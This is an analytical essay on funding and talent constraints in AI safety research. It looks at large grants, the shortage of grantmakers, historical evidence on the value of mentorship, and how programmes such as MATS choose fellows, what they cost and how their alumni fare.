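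In July 2026 Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million, about a third, depends on hiring success and compute needs. Such a condition is ordinary caution towards a new organisation, but it also suggests that Coefficient doubts Resolution can use the whole sum well unless it finds the right people.

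Resolution has hired quickly so far. Its launch announcement set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it was approaching 30 after a couple of months, during which it also merged with Timaeus. The people who came from Timaeus and the institute were already doing alignment research, so most of the field's gain from them must come from better working conditions, such as more compute and closer contact with colleagues. Hires from outside the field add more. Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If it succeeds, it will bring new researchers into the field.

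Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Goolsbee's results suggest we should expect this where the right people are scarce. Resolution says the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one limit on how much funding the field can use, and acknowledges that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentorship. To offset some of this, it intends to publish openly, hopes to share its automation tools with similar organisations, and will pass on a small part of the grant to other groups.

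Automation could change the answer. If AI agents can write the code, run the experiments and check the proofs, a group can buy much of the work it now gets from students. According to Resolution, this has become feasible since late 2025, but today's models fall short of the best human researchers in judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, a skill that people learn through long experience and intensive mentorship. In the worked example, this automation would raise the first number, students, to almost any level the group could afford, but supervision would stay at six and become the limit even sooner. Money would replace supervisors only if the models acquired that judgement too.

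### The people who give the money away

Donors usually rely on grantmakers to find projects, investigate them and recommend which to fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, that 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. Hazell described it as a quick guess and had low confidence in it. If it is right, Coefficient's planned $1 billion for 2026 is $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker, not counting other funders' money.

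Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of grantmakers directly limits the field. He expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. The shortage has grown partly because Coefficient now does more of the slowest kind of grantmaking, in which staff look for a gap in the field, find someone who could start an organisation to fill it, and help that person set it up. They closed one open call for proposals to make time for this. Coefficient similarly names staff time as the main limit on doing more.

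Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. A commenter on the post divided a rough guess of 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. That doesn't look like an impossible load, especially when many grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison is with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding. That is fair in principle, but nobody can count those people, and a loose definition would include almost everyone.

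Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also objected, naming five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers for a month or two to give millions to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient doesn't do the same if this works, and why the fund continues if it doesn't.

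Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and not have had time to reassess it, or it may still be in Coefficient's queue. The last two reasons come from a shortage of staff, whereas Coefficient chooses its standard. Coefficient could spend faster by investigating less, and it has already moved in that direction by requiring only one person besides the investigator to approve a typical grant.

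Hiring more grantmakers can also draw people away from research, since the best candidates know the field well and can judge people, and many of them could lead or manage research instead. Coefficient hires some generalists straight out of university, but Muehlhauser says it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. The review speculates that faster growth might lower the quality of decisions, though neither funder has said so.

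### What rejections can prove

One objection is that money must still be a limit if people with good ideas can't get grants. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applicants, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

The total number of rejections, however, is weak evidence that a lack of money is holding back research. Some rejected applicants couldn't have done the work they proposed, others would also have needed more compute or a better supervisor, and some will have found the money elsewhere. Money was the limit only for applicants who lacked nothing else, and a rejection count doesn't separate them from the rest. The count also depends on how easy it is to apply. A fund that asks for a short expression of interest from any discipline will reject more people than one that asks for fifty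 pages, even if the same number of strong groups want its money.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also admit fewer people than they have room for. These figures come from the author's own unpublished research, so they call for some caution. If they are right, a shortage of money for places can't be the main reason those programmes turn people away. They may have very high standards or too few mentors.

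The 41 applicants who reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but got no grant are better evidence, because the institute had already judged their proposals worth a full assessment. The institute could get the best evidence by comparing what those who just missed a grant and those who just got one had produced after a few years. If the unsuccessful groups did much the same research with other money, the grants added little, but if they went back to their old subjects, they had lacked the money to do the research. Few groups would be near the line, so only a large difference would show up, but the comparison would still be more useful to a funder than another count of applications.

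80,000 Hours describes Coefficient's aim as doing at least 2,000 times as much good with each dollar as a person earning $50,000 a year would get from it. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), Coefficient has lowered that to 1,000 times this year. Some projects that would have failed the old standard can now pass, which suggests that a limited budget caused some earlier refusals. Coefficient will also now accept half as much good from its last dollar. The standard applies across many causes, including global health, so the change doesn't show how far returns have fallen in AI safety.

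### How much more money may come

The largest forecasts assume that employees and foundations will give away shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies were on the stock market. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that also depends on both listings. Both forecasts cover every cause the donors might support, from malaria to animal welfare, and not only AI safety.

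Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL in November 2026. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet. The amounts also depend on the share price, so a fall in AI stocks could cut the field's income just after its organisations had hired, much as the NIH budget fell after it had doubled.

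Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. If it were 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026. In KSL's story, Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." His organisation matches donors with scientific projects and helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. New money in 2027 could pay for GPUs that year and for doctoral students from the autumn. Even the fastest of those students would not finish before 2030, so until then their supervisors would have to be people who are already experienced researchers.

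## What does a senior mentor add to a junior researcher's work?

A mentor is an experienced researcher, not necessarily a formal supervisor, who guides a junior researcher's choice of problem, experiments and writing. Much of what a mentor adds is the judgement to tell which problems and experiments are worth the time, a skill researchers call "research taste". A newcomer can be excellent at programming and mathematics without it.

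Taste matters from the start, when a junior researcher picks a problem. A question can be important but too hard to answer with three months and a few GPUs. Nobody can settle in that time whether a superhuman system would be honest, but a small team can find out whether adding one line to the training prompts reduces cheating on coding tests. To narrow a large question to a small one that still matters, a researcher has to know what today's models can do, which tools exist and what others have already tried.

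A mentor can stop a failing project early. Most experiments don't work at first, and a junior researcher often can't tell a bad idea from a bug in the code. Suppose a fellow on a 12-week programme has a method that still fails in week four. If they keep adjusting it until week ten, they have two weeks left for anything else. A mentor who has seen the same failure before could save them those six weeks. But the mentor could also be wrong and end a project that needed only a few more days.

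Flawed experiments are harder to notice than failed ones because they still produce results. In the inoculation prompting project, for example, part of the measured effect may have come from the change of prompt when the team removed the added line. The team's tests with irrelevant lines only partly ruled this out, and the question needed a follow-up check after publication. An experienced researcher is more likely to ask at the planning stage what else differs between two conditions. Answering the question then takes a few training runs instead of a follow-up paper.

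Four senior people guided that project throughout, and its theory changed along the way, so their guidance may well have affected the outcome. It is hard to say how much, because nobody repeated the project without them. The closest comparison is the work of Tan and colleagues, who had the same idea independently. The idea evidently didn't depend on any one mentor, though mentors may still have improved the experiments.

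Some of what mentors pass on is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to tell when a result looks too good to be true. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, note that techniques in the life sciences often remain partly tacit long after their discovery and spread within close-knit teams. Brian Uzzi, who studies mentorship at Northwestern University, thinks tacit knowledge passes best face to face, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the university's business school. Papers also leave out most failed attempts. A student who finishes two projects a year has ten to learn from after five years, while a supervisor of eight such students sees 16 every year and can warn one student about another's mistake.

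Finally, a mentor can vouch for a junior researcher. An employer can't easily tell from a paper with eleven authors what the fourth one did, but a mentor can explain it. This may help the junior researcher a great deal but the field only a little. If two people apply for one job, a strong reference mostly affects which of them gets it. The field gains only if the reference leads the employer to make a better choice, or to hire someone instead of leaving the post empty.

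### The selection problem

Students of eminent scientists tend to do well, but that alone doesn't show that mentorship helped them, because eminent scientists also attract better students. Suppose two supervisors teach equally well, but one is famous. The famous one has first choice of the applicants and takes the five most able, four of whom go on to publish important work. The other takes the next five, and two succeed. The famous supervisor appears twice as good, although neither taught better.

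Students also choose their mentors, and able students can evidently recognise a great scientist before a prize committee does. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had been quite selective about their academic mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won the prize, as *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* recounts.

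Alignment fellowships' reports about their alumni have the same problem. A programme that accepts 3% of its applicants has picked people who would probably have done well anyway. To measure what mentors add, a study needs something that changes the mentors without changing the students.

### The expelled professors

One such event was the Nazi government's purge of German universities. In April 1933 it passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most professors were civil servants. German mathematics departments lost 41 of their 224 professors in 1933 and 1934. These 41 had produced nearly half of the field's research, as measured by citations to papers in leading journals. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost none.

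Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to study 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations, using only papers from before the dismissals. He then calculated how much the dismissals alone had changed each department's quality, and compared the change in students' outcomes between affected and unaffected departments. This comparison cancels out permanent differences between departments and changes that affected all German students in a given year.

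| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain from faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation measures how widely departments differed in quality. Faculty better by one standard deviation raised most of these outcomes by half or more. Losing a professor mid-doctorate is also disruptive, which could make good faculty look more valuable than they are. However, the study also draws on departments whose average quality rose because they lost their weaker mathematicians. Leaving out Jewish students, whom the regime was persecuting, did not change the results.

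Waldinger measured the quality of a whole department, which is the study's main weakness for our question. A better department offers better lectures, seminars and contacts as well as better supervisors, and the study can't separate their effects. Part of the gain may also have been chairs that would otherwise have gone to other students, since Germany had a limited number in mathematics. Lifetime citations are better evidence than chairs that good faculty led to more useful research.

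Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to scientific buildings. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10% of the physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the loss did not last. Scientists were evidently harder to replace than buildings. But a department that loses its best scientists also loses the papers they would have written, so this result doesn't measure their value as mentors. Compute, the nearest modern counterpart to those buildings, is also more central to much of alignment research than buildings were to mid-century science.

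### Prizewinners and busy supervisors

Other studies look at individual mentors but have no purge or other outside shock to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They put mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 measures, including discipline, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. If students choose mentors by their visible record, all six should have attracted equally able students, and any later difference between those students should come from the mentoring.

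Protégés of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves, or 2.1 times after the researchers controlled for other differences. For election to the US National Academy of Sciences, the controls reduced the figure from 4.4 to 1.4. Some of the controls, such as the protégé's own citations, may result from good mentoring, so the lower figures could understate mentoring's effect.

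These comparisons could also overstate what a mentor adds, because students can choose mentors using information that isn't in the data. They visit laboratories, attend talks and ask older students for advice. Zuckerman's laureates seem to have found future prizewinners this way. Ma and colleagues checked for differences in ability and found that both groups of protégés got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. But prizes don't measure only the quality of research. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* describes prizes as increasingly concentrated in a small network of elite scientists and their mentees, so some protégés may have benefited from whom they knew.

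Evaluating a fellowship too early can miss the benefits of mentorship. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, before they pulled ahead. A study that stopped after five years would have made the future prizewinners look like worse mentors. Few alignment fellowships have existed long enough for a ten-year comparison, and researchers who expect AI to change quickly may not want to wait for one.

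How a mentor divides their time may also matter. Ma and colleagues found that protégés of mentors with more students did somewhat worse. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, counted how many students were later trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They compared the real academic family tree with random versions in which the number of students a mentor trained was unrelated to the number their protégés trained. Mathematicians whose own mentor had fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among those whose mentors trained ten or more, protégés from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

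One explanation is that mentors with few students give each of them more attention, and that prolific mentors have less of it to give as their careers go on. Malmgren and colleagues acknowledge that selection could also explain both results. Perhaps ambitious students seek out rising mathematicians, while less ambitious ones join them late in their careers. The number of students a person trains is also an odd measure of success. It correlated with publishing more papers, but, as Lakoski objected in The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?*, it may miss much of what matters in mentorship.

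If supervision gets worse when a mentor takes on more people, an extra student would leave the others less well trained, which could affect the research they do for years afterwards.

### When a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths provide another test, because they are unrelated to how talented a scientist's colleagues are. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They compared 5,267 of their co-authors with similar people whose eminent co-author had lived. Output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% among those who had lost a co-author, and it stayed down.

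The losses suggest that co-authors missed the dead scientist's ideas more than the scientist's influence. Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost about 12%, but those at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. The loss was greater when the dead scientist was highly cited, but not when the scientist was especially well funded. If access to grants had been the main benefit, we might have expected co-authors of scientists with close ties to the main public funder to do worse than the rest, but they did not. Younger co-authors lost more than older ones, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero for co-authors more than about 25 years into their careers.

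This is strong evidence that one person can make others more productive, but all the co-authors were already members of medical faculties. Azoulay and colleagues say they measured effects between laboratories, not the effects of mentorship. The dead scientists' former trainees lost no more productivity than other co-authors, and possibly less. By then the trainees had careers of their own, so this doesn't tell us what the mentor had contributed when the trainees were starting out.

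The studies that best address the selection problem therefore measure something slightly different from mentorship, such as department quality or a colleague's influence. Ma et al. and Malmgren et al. study mentors and their students directly, but can't rule out selection.

None of these studies measures the causal effect of mentorship in alignment research, and it would be a mistake to apply a figure such as 13 percentage points there. A fellowship programme could get a better estimate from its own applicants. When a mentor has one place and two applicants who seem equally good, the programme could choose between them by lot. Ma and colleagues regard random assignment as impossible in practice because it might harm students' careers, but in this case one applicant has to miss out anyway. Some years later, reviewers could compare the two applicants' research without knowing who had won the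 place. Such ties are rare, so several programmes would probably need to pool theirs. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its stipend and compute, unless the other applicant received those without the mentor.

### Can mentors narrow a field?

A mentor who steers students away from bad ideas may also steer them away from good ones. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) examined what happened to small areas of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died. The researchers' collaborators published fewer papers in those areas, but everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. Many of the new papers came from scientists who had not worked in the area before. These papers drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

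Outsiders seem to have stayed out mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still active, not because that scientist controlled grants or journals. Control mattered more after the scientist died. Fewer outsiders entered when the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, or when the area was already tight-knit.

The study warns against applying its results to fields organised differently, and alignment is much younger than most of biomedicine. A young field may need well-known people to attract newcomers at all, as Stuart Russell did when he founded his centre at Berkeley. Publication is also fairly open. Anyone can post a paper online, and most of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences came from authors with no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation. Funding is the greater risk, because one philanthropic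 funder supplies well over half the donations.

Senior researchers disagree about what to work on, which makes it harder to know whose taste to trust. Some think experiments on today's models will teach us a great deal about more capable ones. Others doubt this and would put more effort into mathematical theory. Nobody can yet test whether a method would align a system far more capable than any that exists, so a mentor may be good at choosing experiments that work and publish well and still be wrong about which ones will matter. If five mentors train forty junior researchers, the mentors' judgement shapes the work of all forty.

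This risk affects some kinds of mentoring more than others. A researcher can spot a missing control or a bug without being right about superintelligence, so a student can usually accept such advice from someone whose view of alignment they reject. Advice about which problem to work on depends much more on that view. Mentors could be strict about methods and give students more freedom over topics, at least once the students know enough to choose.

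Some evidence from other sciences supports this approach. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. In their model, a protégé who wrote no papers with the mentor and had a 10% chance of winning a prize would have had only about a 2.4% chance if they had written every paper together. This may be because the ablest students become independent sooner, so it doesn't show that leaving students alone would make them succeed.

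A second mentor with a different background could also help. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under one mentor as doctoral students and another as postdocs. Those who combined the ideas of both were more likely to succeed in academia, and the postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one. This, too, is a correlation. The result is still encouraging for mathematicians or economists who come to alignment after a doctorate, since they have already learned one mentor's way of thinking, but each of them needs an experienced alignment researcher with time to teach them another.

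## How do mentorship programmes work, and why are mentors scarce?

The best documented fellowship programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit in Berkeley and London. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to the copy of its programme page in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*. It also moved to three cohorts a year with its first autumn cohort (MATS, 2026).

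### MATS, step by step

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS asked 12 advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers to rate the researchers who had applied to mentor. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some with scores between 5 and 7 to cover more kinds of research. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. This process gives a small group a lot of influence over what newcomers work on. MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 applicants who studied interpretability, but 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control.

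Fellows apply next. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked for a general application by 6 September, with two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who pass this stage may take further assessments, which for experimental research cover research taste and coding. They then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview applicants or set them tasks, and rank the ones they want. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own, and MATS sends offers in November.

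MATS says it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a website that isn't the programme's own, gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. That is 5.5%, which fits the official range, though nobody has confirmed where the analysis comes from.

Mentors start projects in different ways. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a stream in which Anthropic researchers take fellows as a group and pitch projects to them in the first week. Fellows spend about a week trying out ideas, submit their preferences, and join a project in week two. Other mentors offer a short list of projects, and some set the direction before the fellow arrives.

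MATS fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to the programme's *Frequently asked questions*. Over 12 weeks of 40 hours, that minimum comes to 12 hours of guidance for 480 hours of work. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on theory, two or three hours a week is not unusual. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour twice a week and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code.

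Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks progress, helps when they get stuck, and assists with grant applications and deadlines. The manager doesn't have to supply the research ideas. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

Fellows in the January MATS cohort will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute, plus travel, housing and meals. On technical tracks the compute budget can reach $16,000 a month, according to the programme's announcement (MATS, 2026). Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for 2026. MATS has since raised the stipend and compute budget by a total of $16,200, from $15,000 and $12,000 in summer 2026. If Kidd's estimate assumed the summer terms and other costs haven't changed, an extra fellow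 now costs about $57,000, and 120 of them would cost about $6.8 million, which Coefficient Giving could easily afford.

After the 12 weeks, fellows who have a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them time to finish papers and look for work. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that 75% of fellows had published results in some form, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Another 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Most fellows had aimed for a job at a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to get one and did. These percentages look like fractions of 18 people, so different outcomes for a few fellows would have changed them a lot.

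### How the other programmes compare

SPAR, a part-time, remote programme run by the nonprofit Kairos, takes more people than MATS and requires less of each. In autumn 2025 it had 80 projects and 309 participants, according to Kairos, and SPAR describes the following round as about 50% larger. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, according to SPAR, and a typical project has about four participants. If one mentor divides that time equally, each participant gets between half an hour and two and a half hours a week. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so MATS fellows could mentor there soon after finishing their fellowship.

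The four-month Anthropic Fellows Program pays a stipend of $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's notice to its students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*. That is about 2.4 times what MATS pays, though MATS also covers housing. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. The next cohort also has tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), so future totals may include people who aren't doing safety research.

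OpenAI's pilot safety fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get API credits and mentorship but no access to internal systems, according to OpenAI (2026). Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026), a news summary, reports that the weekly stipend is the same as Anthropic's and the compute allowance is similar.

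| Programme | Length | Mentor's time | Compute | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (January 2027) | 12 weeks full-time, with a possible 6–12 more months | At least 1 hour a week per fellow | $8,000–16,000 a month, depending on track | Research plan, then a presentation |
| SPAR | 3 months part-time | 2–10 hours a week per mentor | No standard budget advertised | Research project and a demo day |
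| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months full-time | "Close mentorship", no set hours | About $15,000 a month | Public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | "Ongoing mentorship", no set hours | API credits, reportedly about $15,000 a month | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Doctorate | Usually 3–6 years | Depends on the supervisor | Depends on the group | Thesis, usually with several papers |

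The largest difference between a fellowship and a doctorate is the total amount of supervision. A supervisor who met a doctoral student for one hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would give 225 hours over five years, compared with the MATS minimum of 12. A doctoral student also has more time to abandon a project and start another. But fellowships reach people much sooner, and they let researchers at companies or nonprofits mentor without holding a university post.

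### Are mentors really scarce?

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the field had many talented junior researchers and few people who could supervise them. Even an organisation with money to hire can assign each senior researcher only so many juniors before supervision gets worse. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, but juniors struggle to reach that point without first being supervised somewhere. The interviewees also expected AI agents to reduce demand for junior technical work within a few years.

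Supervision didn't limit hiring everywhere. Some larger organisations could have managed more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. When frontier companies need engineers to put safety research into products, they often choose existing staff, who already know the company's systems.

MATS has an interest in these findings, because it asks donors to fund it to remedy talent shortages. It chose which organisations to include from its own knowledge of the field, and three of its funders are among the grantmakers that rely on the same diagnosis. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Still, MATS mostly trains juniors, so a shortage of junior researchers would have promoted the programme better than the shortage of supervisors it reported.

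There is little independent evidence for the shortage of mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports it, and adds that research by BlueDot, an organisation that trains newcomers, found a need for senior people. But the review acknowledges that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, so it isn't a separate confirmation. Resolution offers better evidence because it doesn't run a fellowship and has plenty of money, yet it reports the same shortage and plans to hire in just the way Teichman's interviewees describe.

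MATS had more willing mentors than it could use, but a shortage of mentors whom its advisers rated highly. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to mentor and together wanted about 223 fellows, in a cohort that had room for 80. For the following summer, 115 applied. MATS still struggled to fill the 80 winter places. Some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them, and after turning to its waiting list it ended up with 77.

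Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than hiring a junior researcher. A MATS mentor may spend about an hour a week for three months, while the programme pays the fellow and provides a research manager. An employer has to fund the salary and may have to supervise the person for years. A researcher could therefore reasonably want to mentor two fellows but be unwilling to hire either of them.

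The number of mentors can also grow faster than the amount of mentoring. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, MATS went from 20 mentors to a planned 100, but its cohort only about doubled, so the average fell from about three fellows per mentor to just over one. Part of this drop may reflect how mentors are counted, since two people who mentor together can count as one mentor or two. But it is also consistent with few researchers having five hours a week to mentor, even though many have one.

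Demand for supervision may soon be much higher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, but gives no source for that range. The total presumably includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, which could account for several hundred people a round. The review also cites an unpublished figure that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, roughly half the rate at MATS, one of the best-known fellowships.

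Even the lower figure of 2,000 fellows is more than three times the roughly 600 full-time equivalents counted in technical AI safety in 2025. If most of these fellows took full-time research jobs, the field would have to supervise more newcomers from one year than it had researchers in 2025. But many will return to their studies or other work, and some will take a second fellowship, which would count them twice.

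### Do 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety?

MATS often tells applicants and donors that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. Kidd's version of this claim covers people who took part before 2025. The programme's website now gives 75% for people who took part before 2026, and describes their work as "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The lower figure may not mean that results have got worse, because recent fellows have had less time to find jobs.

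In a survey by MATS (2024), 78% of the 72 alumni who responded from its first four programmes said they were working on alignment. That total combined two quite different groups, the 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher may have a two-year grant or may be living on savings between job applications.

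Only 46% of alumni responded, leaving about 85 who didn't. The true share working on alignment could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 did, to about 90%, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to respond. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. That would reduce the problem of missing answers, though someone would still have to decide which jobs count as safety.

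A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Kidd gave a total of 446 alumni at around that time, so probably fewer than a third responded. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, on the same unofficial site as the selection analysis, warns that the respondents were self-selected and unusually engaged and successful.

The effect of MATS also depends on what its fellows would have done without it. According to MATS, 24% of the winter 2023–24 cohort said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment (fellows could give more than one answer). MATS may have improved the first group's work, but it didn't bring them into the field.

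If 80 of every 100 fellows end up in AI safety but 50 of them would have got there anyway, the programme has added 30 people. At $57,000 a fellow, each additional researcher costs $190,000, compared with about $71,000 if all 80 are counted. This could still be a good use of money, particularly if the other 50 also do better research as a result, but the programme adds far fewer researchers than the 80% figure suggests.

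Fellows think MATS made a difference. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though only 8% said that MATS had made a publication's quality much higher. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and it is hard for fellows to judge what they would have written without the programme. As with the Alignment Project, people who narrowly missed a place would make a better comparison. There were 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026, according to the unsigned selection analysis.

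None of this can be generalised to other fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites another count across several programmes, also near 80%, but treats it with caution. The review's author suspects that short or remote programmes keep fewer people in the field.

### A model of mentor supply

Training juniors today can relieve the shortage later, if some of them become mentors. Suppose each mentor trains four people a year, 5% of those people become mentors four years after they finish, and 10% of mentors leave each year. If M is the number of mentors,

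M(next year) = 0.9 × M(this year) + 4 × 0.05 × M(four years ago)

After some years this settles into steady growth. If the number of mentors is multiplied by g each year, then

g = 0.9 + 0.2 / g⁴

and g is about 1.06, or growth of 6% a year. The division by g⁴ is there because today's new mentors trained under the smaller number of mentors who were active four years ago.

| Trainees per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Mentors who leave each year | Long-run growth in mentors |
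|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 8 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 10% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 10% | 0% |

If mentors take eight trainees each and teach them just as well, growth in the number of mentors rises to about 14%. But if trainees get less attention and the share who become mentors halves as a result, growth falls back to 6%. The programme would then have twice as many alumni as it would with smaller groups, but no more mentors. Even in the better case, the extra mentors would take more than four years to appear.

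Keeping mentors works faster. Cutting departures from 10% to 5% a year raises growth to 9%, and the benefit begins at once. Recruiting experienced people from other fields, equal to 5% of existing mentors each year, has the same effect in this model. Preparing trainees to become mentors in two years instead of four does surprisingly little, with growth reaching only about 7%.

These numbers are invented, and the 5% is both the most important and the hardest to know. If it were 2.5%, with four trainees per mentor, the number of mentors wouldn't grow at all. The model also leaves out working researchers who hadn't mentored for MATS before, who must have supplied most of the recent growth. MATS's mentor numbers rose about fivefold in two and a half years, or roughly 90% a year, and training could hardly have produced that. The programme can't rely on recruiting these researchers indefinitely,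 because it will run out of people to ask.

### Making mentors' time go further

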